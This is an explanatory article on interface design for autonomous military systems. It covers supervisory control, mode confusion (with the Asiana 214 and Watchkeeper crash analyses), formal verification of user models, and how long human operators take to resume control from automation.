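# Human-machine interaction design for autonomous military systems: mode awareness, handover and operator trust

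## What the operator of an autonomous military system does

Human-machine interaction design is the branch of engineering that determines what a system shows its operator, which controls the operator has, and how the two divide the work. In an autonomous military system, such as an uncrewed aircraft or a naval gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, software does much of the flying, searching or aiming. People still choose the task, monitor it and step in when it goes wrong. Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that no system yet operates entirely without human control or supervision.

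Problems arise when operators misread what the machine is doing, get control too late to act, or rely on the machine more or less than its performance warrants. Civil aviation, automated driving and shipping have worked on these problems for decades, and armed forces now face them on a much larger scale. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the United States wants a new four-star headquarters for its scattered drone efforts, with initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

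### Three jobs

A large remotely operated aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, has a pilot and a sensor operator who sit side by side in a ground station, sometimes on another continent. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people even for a single first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. The crew includes the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

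Drone operators cannot feel the aircraft shake or hear its engine. They monitor it through a screen and a radio link, and if jamming or terrain cuts the link, most of today's drones fall or drift off course. In studies of reconnaissance missions that Puscas summarises, operators wanted to "fly the camera", which meant putting it where the mission needed it and letting the vehicle fly itself. Designers responded with interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw.

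Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes how crews operate Phalanx and Goalkeeper, the close-in guns that defend warships as a last resort. The crew activates the gun and sets upper and lower limits for features such as a target's speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches for, detects, tracks and fires at anything that fits this profile. People supervise it in real time and can physically disable it if it stops responding to commands. Because the gun will also fire at a friendly aircraft that fits the profile, much of the crew's work is keeping track of which aircraft are nearby and deciding whether the gun should be on. Land-based air defence carries the same danger, and American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

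In the newest of the three jobs, a pilot or soldier directs uncrewed machines that work alongside them. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters, whose pilots would give them tasks. On the ground, Anduril offers its Altius drones as cheap machines that work in teams, each commanded by one person, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. These operators assign tasks while flying an aircraft or trying to survive in a trench, so they have little attention for any one machine.

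In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) see this as a move from control to command. They compare it with mission command, the doctrine in which a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out the rest. It is unsettled how far a machine can fill the subordinate's role. Hepworth and colleagues considered each principle of mission command in turn and answered "yes and no" for several of them.

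### Supervising instead of steering

The pilot of a first-person-view drone still steers by hand for much of the flight. The other operators mostly exercise *supervisory control*, which means they set goals for an automated system, monitor it and intervene when needed.

A supervisor has to know the system's *mode*, which is the state that determines what the system does by itself and what each operator input will do. The same push on a stick might bank an aircraft in one mode, swing its camera in another and do nothing in a third.

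Two modes can differ only in what happens if the operator does nothing. Under *consent control* the machine acts only after a person approves, while under *veto control* it acts unless a person stops it in time. If the operator is distracted or the link drops, a system under consent control holds its fire and a system under veto control goes ahead. The same hardware can support either mode. Anduril has marketed the Altius with a supervising operator who can intervene, which is veto control, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each potential target, which is consent control.

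Either way, the person's decision is only as good as their grasp of events. Researchers call this grasp *situation awareness*, and the standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels:

1. Perception: noticing what is there. A tactical commander knows the position, type and capabilities of the forces in the area.
2. Comprehension: understanding what it means. The commander sees how a group of enemy aircraft bears on the objective.
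3. Projection: anticipating what comes next. The commander expects an attack of a certain kind in a certain place.

Someone who supervises an autonomous system needs all three levels, perception, comprehension and projection, for both the battlefield and the machine. If a ship's gun is in automatic mode while a friendly aircraft returns, the operator may perceive both facts and still fail to comprehend that the aircraft's speed and angle fall within the gun's limits, or to project that the gun will fire when the aircraft comes within range. A good status display lets the operator observe the system's status, but Puscas says an interface also has to let the operator predict the system's behaviour and influence it.

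### Which part of the work the machine does

Engineers long described automation with a single ten-step scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. It runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting and disregarding the person. Consent control is step five and veto control is step six. A single scale cannot properly describe a system that is highly automated in one respect and barely in another.

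Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can be automated to a different level, from low to high. Under this model, designers first judge any proposed combination of levels by its effect on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

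A close-in gun of the Phalanx type fits into the model like this:

| Stage | What the gun does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Searches for and detects objects | Follows the wider picture around the ship |
| Analysing it | Tracks objects and compares them with the profile | Sets the limits of the profile beforehand |
| Deciding | Selects whatever fits | Activates the gun, and can override it |
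| Acting | Aims and fires | Can disable the gun physically |

Automation is high in every row, although Schraagen notes that these guns date from the 1970s and use no artificial intelligence. The crew makes its main decisions earlier, when it sets the limits and activates the gun. An Altius drone under consent control would have the same high levels in three rows and a lower one at "deciding". But its operator approves or rejects a target using information that the machine has gathered and analysed. If the machine makes an error in either of those stages, the operator may approve a mistake with no way to detect it.

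### Who selects the target

Military policy uses a narrower test, sorting weapons by who selects the target. There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, and most discussions start from US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises.

- With a **semi-autonomous** weapon, a person selects the target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those. A missile that steers itself to a target someone has picked belongs here. The common shorthand is a human "in the loop".
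- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it: a human "on the loop".
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention: a human "out of the loop".

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Schraagen points out that under the directive, an off switch does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, though people often assume it does. Phalanx can select its own targets, so it counts as autonomous even with a crew watching it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the user of such a weapon does not know or choose the exact target, time or place of the attack, because something in the environment triggers it.

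The boundary is hard to draw when the target is a "specific group". Just Security's article gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a person still selected those targets. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change. The categories specify only who has the authority to select targets or halt an engagement. They do not address whether a supervisor will notice in time that an engagement needs halting, which psychologists had questioned long before the directive was written.

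### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of those doubts. It is a short paper about industrial process control, but its argument applies almost unchanged to a gun crew. Designers tend to regard the operator as slow and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

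Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has watched the machine do the job for months will be clumsier at it than one who did it yesterday. An operator who has not been controlling the process must also work out its current state under time pressure. And because operators are called in when something is already wrong, they need more than ordinary skill. Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of supervisors had learned the work by hand, an advantage their successors would lack.

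Operators also have difficulty monitoring a computer's decisions. Designers install the computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more information, yet they ask a person to check its decisions as it makes them. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. Ironically, the most successful systems may need the largest investment in operator training because they hardly ever need the operator's help.

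Bainbridge relied on reasoning rather than an experiment, but later research has largely supported her argument. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Performance in failures was most likely to suffer once automation moved from analysing information (the second stage of the Parasuraman model) to choosing the action (the third). Endsley describes a similar "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must.

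Better displays and more training may not help operators. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, and applies it to the field's standard tools: training, procedures, design and more automation. Many of the specialists Puscas cites similarly argue that tidy interfaces hide a system's complexity from users without reducing it. The fact that a remedy is standard practice is therefore weak evidence that it works.

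### Watching for something that rarely happens

Boredom makes these problems worse. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. After the first half hour they missed more of the jumps, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's work to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

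That figure should not be applied directly to a warship, because a crew on watch talks, moves about and shares the work, none of which Mackworth's volunteers could do. The decline in vigilance itself is harder to dismiss. Researchers have found similar problems even in experienced air traffic controllers whose role had become passive, and Puscas concludes that it is unreasonable to expect sustained vigilance from supervisors. One expert told Puscas that in command centres often nothing happens, then suddenly something does, and getting back into the problem is difficult "no matter how good the interface is".

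To keep operators alert, the British defence ministry's concepts centre suggests that interfaces should have them search for defined objects or explore anomalies. Another proposal is to prompt operators periodically to check the system's status, though this comes from an interview, not a trial with crews. Endsley makes the more demanding proposal of giving operators meaningful tasks. This means automating less, or at least differently, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of having one person direct many machines.

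### What changes in war

Some civilian knowledge about how people work with robots applies easily to military systems. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of searching for survivors after a disaster, which is similar enough to military surveillance that the same methods work. Their counterexample is a surgical robot moved from a civilian hospital to a military one. The operation is the same, but bandwidth is scarce, signals arrive late or drop out, and the people work under stresses that the designers never tested for.

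Civil practice usually assumes that a system will operate in an environment much like the one in which engineers tested it, and that nobody is trying to make it fail. In combat, an opponent who learns the limits of a gun's target profile can try to stay just outside them, or send decoys that fit. Civil systems can also often end a bad situation by stopping. An automated car that cannot cope may pull over and wait, but a combat vehicle that does so under fire becomes an easy target, and an air-defence battery that switches itself off leaves whatever it was protecting exposed. Designers therefore need to check whether each civil practice for displays, takeover warnings or training still works in an unfamiliar environment, against an opponent, and when stopping is unsafe.

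## Knowing which mode the system is in

*Mode awareness* means knowing a system's current mode, what it will do next and what will change it. *Mode confusion* is believing the system is in one mode when it is in another. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares a cockpit to a universal remote control. A user presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the remote is still set to the television, so the television turns off. Some people, including pilots, found this so frustrating that they went back to using separate remotes.

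The remote worked correctly, and its owner pressed the intended button. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats a mode error as a joint breakdown. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on the mode, so a remedy can address either one.

### How operators lose track

Most of what researchers know about mode confusion comes from airliners with "glass cockpits", in which screens replace dials and a flight computer can fly nearly the whole route. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied the crews of these aircraft for NASA, combining reports from daily operations with an experiment on what pilots understood about the flight computer. Their 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, used the findings to explain more generally how mode awareness fails.

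The more modes a system has, the harder it is to know which one it is in. Each mode is easy to justify because it saves work in some situation, but the pilot has to learn them all, remember when each applies and keep track of which is active. An autopilot that controls the aircraft's path and an autothrottle that controls its engines also have separate modes, and what the aircraft does depends on the combination.

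On older devices, a user with a good memory could keep track of the mode, since it changed only when somebody changed it. Newer automation also makes *indirect mode changes*, which the operator did not command. A sensor, a timer, a limit or another system may trigger them. For example, an autopilot switches from climbing to level flight by itself when it reaches the chosen altitude, so a pilot can lose track of the mode without touching anything.

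Feedback about mode changes is usually weak. In the airliners that the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes, the crew learn the mode from short green or white text on the main flight display and from small lamps on the control panel. A change may alter only a few letters of that text while the pilot is looking at the runway.

The pilot also needs a correct mental model, meaning a working idea of which modes exist and what leads from one to another. If a transition is missing from that model, even a pilot who reads the new letters may not grasp what the aircraft will do. Such gaps can persist for years because routine flights use only a few of the modes. (The first Boeing 737 MAX crews had no chance of a complete model, since their manuals omitted a flight-control function.)

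### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the approach in the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014):

1. The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". But the altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb.
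2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. Moving the levers caused the autothrottle to change to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
4. The pilot lowered the nose. Speed fell to the correct 137 knots and went on falling, with the engines still at idle.
5. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were low and slow. They began to abort the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

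This accident involved all the factors Sarter and Woods describe. The pilot flying had asked for idle thrust, and the autothrottle went into HOLD as a side effect. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The pilot flying had also not announced the first mode selection. The slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors* place that selection just before the other pilot set the flaps, which probably took that pilot's attention. Investigators also found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle work together in this mode.

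The flight directors are guidance bars on the pilots' displays, each with its own switch. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that held 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then one back on, but on this approach the two were never off together. A pilot would need an unusually complete mental model of the automation to know that the switches for the guidance bars could affect whether the autothrottle maintained airspeed.

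Mode confusion was one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB's statement of probable cause also cites a badly managed descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to go around, and the NTSB listed fatigue as a contributing factor. Asiana blamed the design, arguing that the autothrottle should have maintained the airspeed, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about this behaviour. The NTSB asked for both a simpler design and better training, which seems right because any of the three pilots could have read the airspeed, but the design gave them a reason to think they didn't need to.

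### A formal test for missing information

Engineers can look for some of these traps before anyone flies. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann compare two diagrams. The machine model contains every state and every event that moves the machine from one state to another. The user model contains the states the operator distinguishes and the transitions the operator expects, given the display, manual and training. The engineer also needs a task specification, which lists the states the operator must be able to tell apart. An operator may not need to know which of two pumps is running, but does need to know whether the vehicle is about to move.

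The engineer then runs both models together and records their states as a pair (*q*, *p*), with *q* for the machine and *p* for the user. Suppose an event *α* moves the machine from *q* to *q′*. What happens to *p* depends on what the operator can perceive:

- If the operator observes *α* itself, the user model must contain a move from *p* to some *p′* on that event. The pair becomes (*q′*, *p′*).
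- If the interface masks *α*, the operator receives only a signal Π(*α*) that other events may also produce, such as a general-purpose beep. The user model must contain a move on that signal, and the pair again becomes (*q′*, *p′*).
- If the operator perceives nothing, Π(*α*) is empty. The machine moves and the user model does not, so the pair becomes (*q′*, *p*).

An interface passes if it meets two conditions. First, the operator's model of the machine (the user model) must never block the machine model. Blocking occurs when the machine does something the operator can perceive but the user model does not include. Second, no sequence of events may lead to an error state, in which the machine's actual state and its state in the user model differ in a way that matters to the task.

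An uncrewed supply vehicle might have three modes. In manual mode it follows a joystick, in waypoint mode it drives a stored route, and in hold mode it stands still. The "Manual" button switches it to manual mode from either of the others. The "Go" button starts the route from manual or hold, but if the vehicle is already driving the route, "Go" makes it skip to the next waypoint. The designers have also added a timer that makes the vehicle resume its route after 60 seconds in hold. The vehicle gives no sound or message when this happens, and the operator's handbook does not mention the timer.

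| Event | Machine | Operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | Manual |
| Operator presses "Go" | Waypoint | Waypoint |
| Operator presses "Hold" | Hold | Hold |
| Timer runs out, with no signal | **Waypoint** | **Hold** |
| Operator presses "Go" | Waypoint, one point skipped | Waypoint |

The fourth row is an error state, in which the operator believes the vehicle is parked and may send somebody to unload it. In the last row the two models agree again, but the vehicle has dropped a point from its route, perhaps the one that took it around a minefield. Of the nine possible pairs of three machine modes and three user modes, this vehicle can reach four, one of which is dangerous.

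If the designers add a message, "Resuming route", the operator can perceive the change, but the design passes only if training has taught the operator that this change can happen. Without that training, the operator sees a message about something they think cannot happen. A beep that also signals a low battery would be worse, because the operator could not tell from it whether the vehicle is moving. Deleting the timer would remove this mismatch between the vehicle's mode and the operator's belief altogether.

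A person can find the fault in a diagram this small, but a real flight-control system has far too many states to check by eye. A computer can search them all. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that such a proof concerns "an appropriately scaled model" of the system. If the engineers left a sensor fault out of the machine model, the search will not find it. The user model is also idealised, since it describes an operator who remembers the whole manual and perceives every signal. Passing the test therefore shows that the interface supplies enough information, but not that a real operator will take it in.

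### Whether pilots look at the mode display

Eye-tracking studies suggest that pilots often do not know which mode the automation is in. Randall Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour simulator scenario full of awkward automation events, and recorded where they looked. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode display. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves and missed changes the automation made. Sometimes pilots looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

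In 2006, Björklund and colleagues studied two-pilot airline crews in a simulator. Under standard procedure, pilots should look at each mode change and call it out to each other, but the crews often did neither in the prescribed way. In 2013, almost two decades after Sarter and Woods's paper, a working group advising the US Federal Aviation Administration still listed poor mode awareness as a persistent weakness in airline operations.

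Pilots who miss a mode change on the display may still know which mode the aircraft is in. They can often infer it from how the aircraft is behaving, and an experienced pilot who expects a change may not need to read about it. Modes are dangerous when they produce the same behaviour until it is too late to respond. With the levers at idle during a descent, an autothrottle in HOLD behaves just like one that will add power at 137 knots. The crew could not have told the two apart from the aircraft's behaviour until the speed had dropped below 137 knots.

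### What designers can do about it

The most reliable remedy is to remove modes, and especially silent transitions between them, because this works even when nobody is watching the display. However, most modes exist because somebody needs them, which limits how many can be removed. Designers may also be tempted to simplify the display without simplifying the system itself. Giving one name to two internal states that lead to different behaviour leaves the operator worse off, because they are still two modes and the display now hides the difference.

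Designers can also reduce mode errors by giving each control only one function. With separate buttons for "start route" and "skip waypoint", the operator of the supply vehicle could not have dropped a waypoint by accident. Separate controls add clutter, however, and ground stations for drones tend to put most commands on a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, so a designer has to choose which functions should have their own key.

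For the modes that remain, the usual advice is to announce every transition. The eye-tracking results show that there is a limit to how well a silent text message can do this. Sound attracts attention better, but only if it is rare and specific, which it is not in a room full of alarms. Airlines have tried to compensate by having pilots speak each change aloud, which Asiana's crew did not do. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the US airlines' trade association had already called for carriers or their pilots to take near-term action against common mode errors. This was quicker than redesigning the aircraft but did not change the modes themselves.

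Many airliners also display the next mode. White letters typically show an armed mode, meaning one that is ready to engage when some condition is met, and green letters show the active mode. Showing the next mode helps with *projection*, the part of situation awareness that involves anticipating what will happen. But the display covers only changes that the system has been set up to make. On flight 214, HOLD was never armed and engaged as a result of the pilot's hand movement.

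Operators can notice physical cues without reading a display. Boeing's autothrottle moves the thrust levers, so a pilot can feel how much thrust is being commanded. This cue still failed in the San Francisco crash, although the levers were in full view at idle, where the pilot had put them. Operators of uncrewed vehicles have fewer physical cues, since they lack moving levers, engine noise and vibration.

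A warning can also alert operators to the consequence of a mode rather than to the mode itself. The Boeing 777 had a low-airspeed alert, but its designers had intended it to prevent stalls in cruising flight. The NTSB wanted an alert for landing that takes account of speed, height and the time the engines need to respond. Such a warning would work whatever the crew believed about the autothrottle, and it seems a better choice than another line of text for rare, dangerous mismatches. However, designers need to know in advance which consequences to watch for.

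### Watchkeeper: an aircraft that registered a landing in mid-air

Watchkeeper is a British Army reconnaissance drone with an 11-metre wingspan. Its crew send commands from a ground station, and the aircraft's computer moves the control surfaces, including during take-off and landing. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes the landing logic in enough detail to test the civil remedies against it.

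The computer monitors each approach and aborts it if something is out of limits. The inquiry panel listed 21 causes of an abort, including a manual one. Crews could switch off some of the automatic causes with 11 specific overrides, or all of them at once with Master Override. Two of the specific overrides, Ground Proximity and Altitude Deviation, had their functions swapped. This was a known problem, and the panel's evidence included an official document called *Watchkeeper Known Problems and Workarounds*.

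On 2 November 2015 the aircraft WK006 returned to Boscombe Down in fog. Following their reference cards, the crew selected the Altitude Deviation override, which prevents cloud from triggering false ground-proximity aborts. At the start of the approach, more than 300 feet up, the computer switched on two laser altimeters with a useful range of at most 50 metres. The beams reflected off the cloud just below, and both altimeters read less than one metre. In response, the computer opened a short time window for detecting the jolt of touchdown. When the landing had not progressed within 2.8 seconds, the computer aborted it and displayed the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT".

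The crew commanded "Land" again to resume the approach, but the aircraft turned right, towards the first waypoint of the landing route. The landing system had gone into standby after the abort, and in that mode the command had a different effect from the one they wanted. This mode error did no damage because the crew saw the turn and commanded a manual abort six seconds later.

A second approach ended with the same caution. No specific override existed for it, which left Master Override as the only way to stop the aborts. Master Override does not, however, stop the computer from looking for a touchdown. The flight recorder shows what followed on the third approach:

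| Time | Aircraft | Landing software |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46 | Begins the approach at 362 feet, above cloud | Altimeters read under a metre; touchdown window opens |
| 15:49:47 | Pitches down to reach the glide path | Registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48 | Descending | Window times out; Master Override suppresses the abort |
| 15:49:49 | Passes 325 feet | Registers "on ground"; landing state returns to Approach |
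| 15:50:46 | Reaches the runway at about 23 feet | Skips the levelling-off and pushes the nose down, to press the nose wheel onto the runway |
| 15:50:48 | Hits the runway 35 degrees nose-down | |

For almost a minute, WK006 flew a normal-looking approach with "on ground" stored in its computer. The landing state was correctly Approach. But at 23 feet, Approach leads to opposite actions depending on whether "on ground" is set, so under the definition used here it is two different modes with the same name.

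The panel named three causal factors in the crash: the use of laser altimeter readings at that height, the cloud, and flawed software logic. The crew's choice of Master Override was only a contributory factor, so it would be wrong to blame the crash mainly on mode confusion. The panel considered that choice premature. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and flown for less than five, so the crew could have waited for better weather or asked for advice. The head of the Defence Safety Authority (2016) attributed the decision to use Master Override partly to weak supervision and the crew's lack of understanding of the system, and added that poor documents had not helped.

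The crew saw Master Override as a way to make the aircraft land, but did not understand that it also removed the one protection that had twice saved the aircraft after it falsely detected a touchdown. The caution they kept seeing, "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", gave little hint of this because it did not tell them that the computer had been searching for the runway from 300 feet up.

Displaying the stored "on ground" value might have saved WK006. The manual abort still works under Master Override and has its own key, and any abort resets the value to "in air". A crew who saw "ON GROUND" at 325 feet would have had most of a minute to press the abort key. This is speculation, and it assumes the crew would have looked at the display.

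The formal test should have caught the fault, provided someone could write down the machine model, but hardly anyone in Britain could. The panel read the software specification under the manufacturers' supervision. According to the head of the Defence Safety Authority, the panel never understood the logic well enough to judge whether other conditions might produce a false touchdown. It recommended that the project team review the logic for every such condition, which would supply the machine model, and put a full description of the logic in the crew's documents, which would supply the user model.

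The panel had reason to worry about other conditions, because this was the second such loss. In October 2014 WK031 had crashed in Wales. According to FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*, its crew distrusted the laser altimeters over a wet runway and selected Master Override to prevent an abort. With the altimeters disqualified, the computer began checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of one, and then registered movement caused by a gust as a landing. The manufacturer, Thales, suggested several changes, including adding a physical sensor to the wheels and preventing the computer from checking for touchdown this early under Master Override. Work on these changes stalled, and WK006 crashed just over a year after WK031.

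Watchkeeper shows how military use can lead designers to replace a physical cue with a software inference. Its predecessor had a mechanical switch on the main landing gear. Watchkeeper had to operate from rough strips, which could damage such a switch, so the designers replaced it with software that infers a landing from acceleration and pitch. They kept a switch on the nose wheel to stop the laser and radar from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it to decide whether the aircraft had landed.

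In June 2018 Watchkeeper WK050 touched down in Wales, but its computer did not register the landing in time and began an automatic go-around. The crew saw the aircraft leaving the runway for the grass and cut its engine. By then it was flying again, and it came down in a tree. This is the Watchkeeper loss that best fits mode confusion, because the crew acted as if the aircraft was landing when it had already switched to a go-around. Cutting the engine would have been sensible a few seconds earlier. The obvious remedy is an unmistakable signal that the aircraft is aborting the landing and climbing away, although a crew with seconds to act may not have time to absorb it.

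Other Watchkeeper crashes had different causes. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers an aircraft that crashed in February 2017. Janes reports that ice in its airspeed probe disrupted the flight-control system until the aircraft stalled. A better mode display would not have prevented the icing. But the authority's former director general criticised Thales and the defence ministry for giving Watchkeeper crews "a disproportionate level of complexity", the same complaint Sarter and Woods made about airliners.

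### Drone boats and a taxiing drone

Accident reports from newer programmes are usually less detailed, which makes it easy to blame mode confusion without enough evidence. In August 2025 Reuters reported on two accidents in US Navy trials of drone boats. In one, a boat stalled and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters' source attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software that controlled them.

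The towing accident resembles the supply vehicle that resumes its route by itself. People do not normally tow a boat that they expect to drive off. But if the crew knew that the engine could respond to commands and a faulty command arrived, they had the mode right and the software was wrong. To call it mode confusion, an investigator would have to establish what mode the boat was in, what the people around it believed and what the interface showed them. The public account establishes none of these. It does point to a hazard that airliners have less often, since the boat and its autonomy software came from different companies. Each can have its own modes, and a display that reads only one of them may be accurate and still mislead. (When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, its crew had lost track of which console was steering, a failure of handover.)

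In an Australian incident, a drone was taxiing with its automatic mode still partly engaged. An operator who thinks of automation as either on or off will not recognise partial engagement as a separate mode. The Asiana pilot was in a similar position after disconnecting the autopilot, because the autothrottle was still connected but no longer controlling speed. The drone incident was mode confusion if the crew believed they had full manual control, but a missed step in a procedure if they knew they had not finished disengaging the automation. A single control that disengages all the automation would address either problem on a taxiway, where an aircraft can stop. In the air or under fire, switching everything off at once could leave the operator with more to control than one person can manage.

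## Taking control back from the machine

A *handover* is any transfer of control authority, including one between two people or two control stations. A *takeover* is a handover in which a person takes control from the machine. Disengaging the automation takes a moment, but the person then has to work out what is happening, choose a response and bring the vehicle back under steady control.

Most measurements of takeovers come from automated driving. SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a *takeover request*.

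### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is reading on a phone when the car detects a crash blocking the lane ahead. The takeover has five steps:

1. Noticing: the driver hears a chime and recognises it as a takeover request.
2. Rebuilding situation awareness: the driver looks up, finds the obstacle and checks the mirrors for other traffic.
3. Deciding: the driver chooses between braking and changing lanes.
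4. Acting: the driver puts the phone down, takes the wheel and starts to steer or brake.
5. Stabilising: the driver corrects the first input until the car is again holding its lane and speed.

The steps overlap, since a driver can start reaching for the wheel before seeing the obstacle. Researchers usually stop timing during the fourth step. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as ending with the first deliberate input, usually measured as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or moving the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel. Most published takeover times therefore exclude the time spent stabilising the vehicle, and timing can stop before the driver has finished step two.

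### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Many of the studies had compared two conditions directly, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate the effect of each:

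| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

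*\* Five or fewer studies.*

The *time budget* is the time between the takeover request and the moment the automation reaches its limit. Drivers with a larger budget took longer to take over, for example because they checked the mirrors or adjusted the seat. The mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how urgent the experimenters made the scenarios. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent.

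Most earlier experiments had hurried drivers, so Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control without time pressure. In a simulator travelling at 70 mph, 26 people read a newspaper or monitored the system until they were asked to take over, with no hazard ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in the longest of those times. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the whole range of drivers rather than the average one.

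Zhang and colleagues agree that averages are a poor guide to safety, because the outliers cause the crashes. They warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the averages exclude drivers who never responded.

### Hands return before control does

A driver who has resumed steering may still not know what the surrounding cars are doing. In a 2017 laboratory study, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to mark the cars' positions on a plan of the road. Longer clips made the positions more accurate, but this improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The viewers had nothing else to do, so a driver who is also reaching for the wheel might need longer.

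Drivers can take even longer to steer smoothly again. In 2014 Natasha Merat and colleagues switched off the automation in a driving simulator and found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A driver who is still stabilising the car has less capacity to deal with a second problem, even if a crash is not imminent.

Pressing drivers to take over quickly can worsen their control of the vehicle. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites several experiments in which a quick first response coincided with poorer control of steering or speed. Zhang and colleagues likewise point to drivers who braked or steered violently when time was short. A manufacturer that cuts the average takeover time could therefore make takeovers more dangerous.

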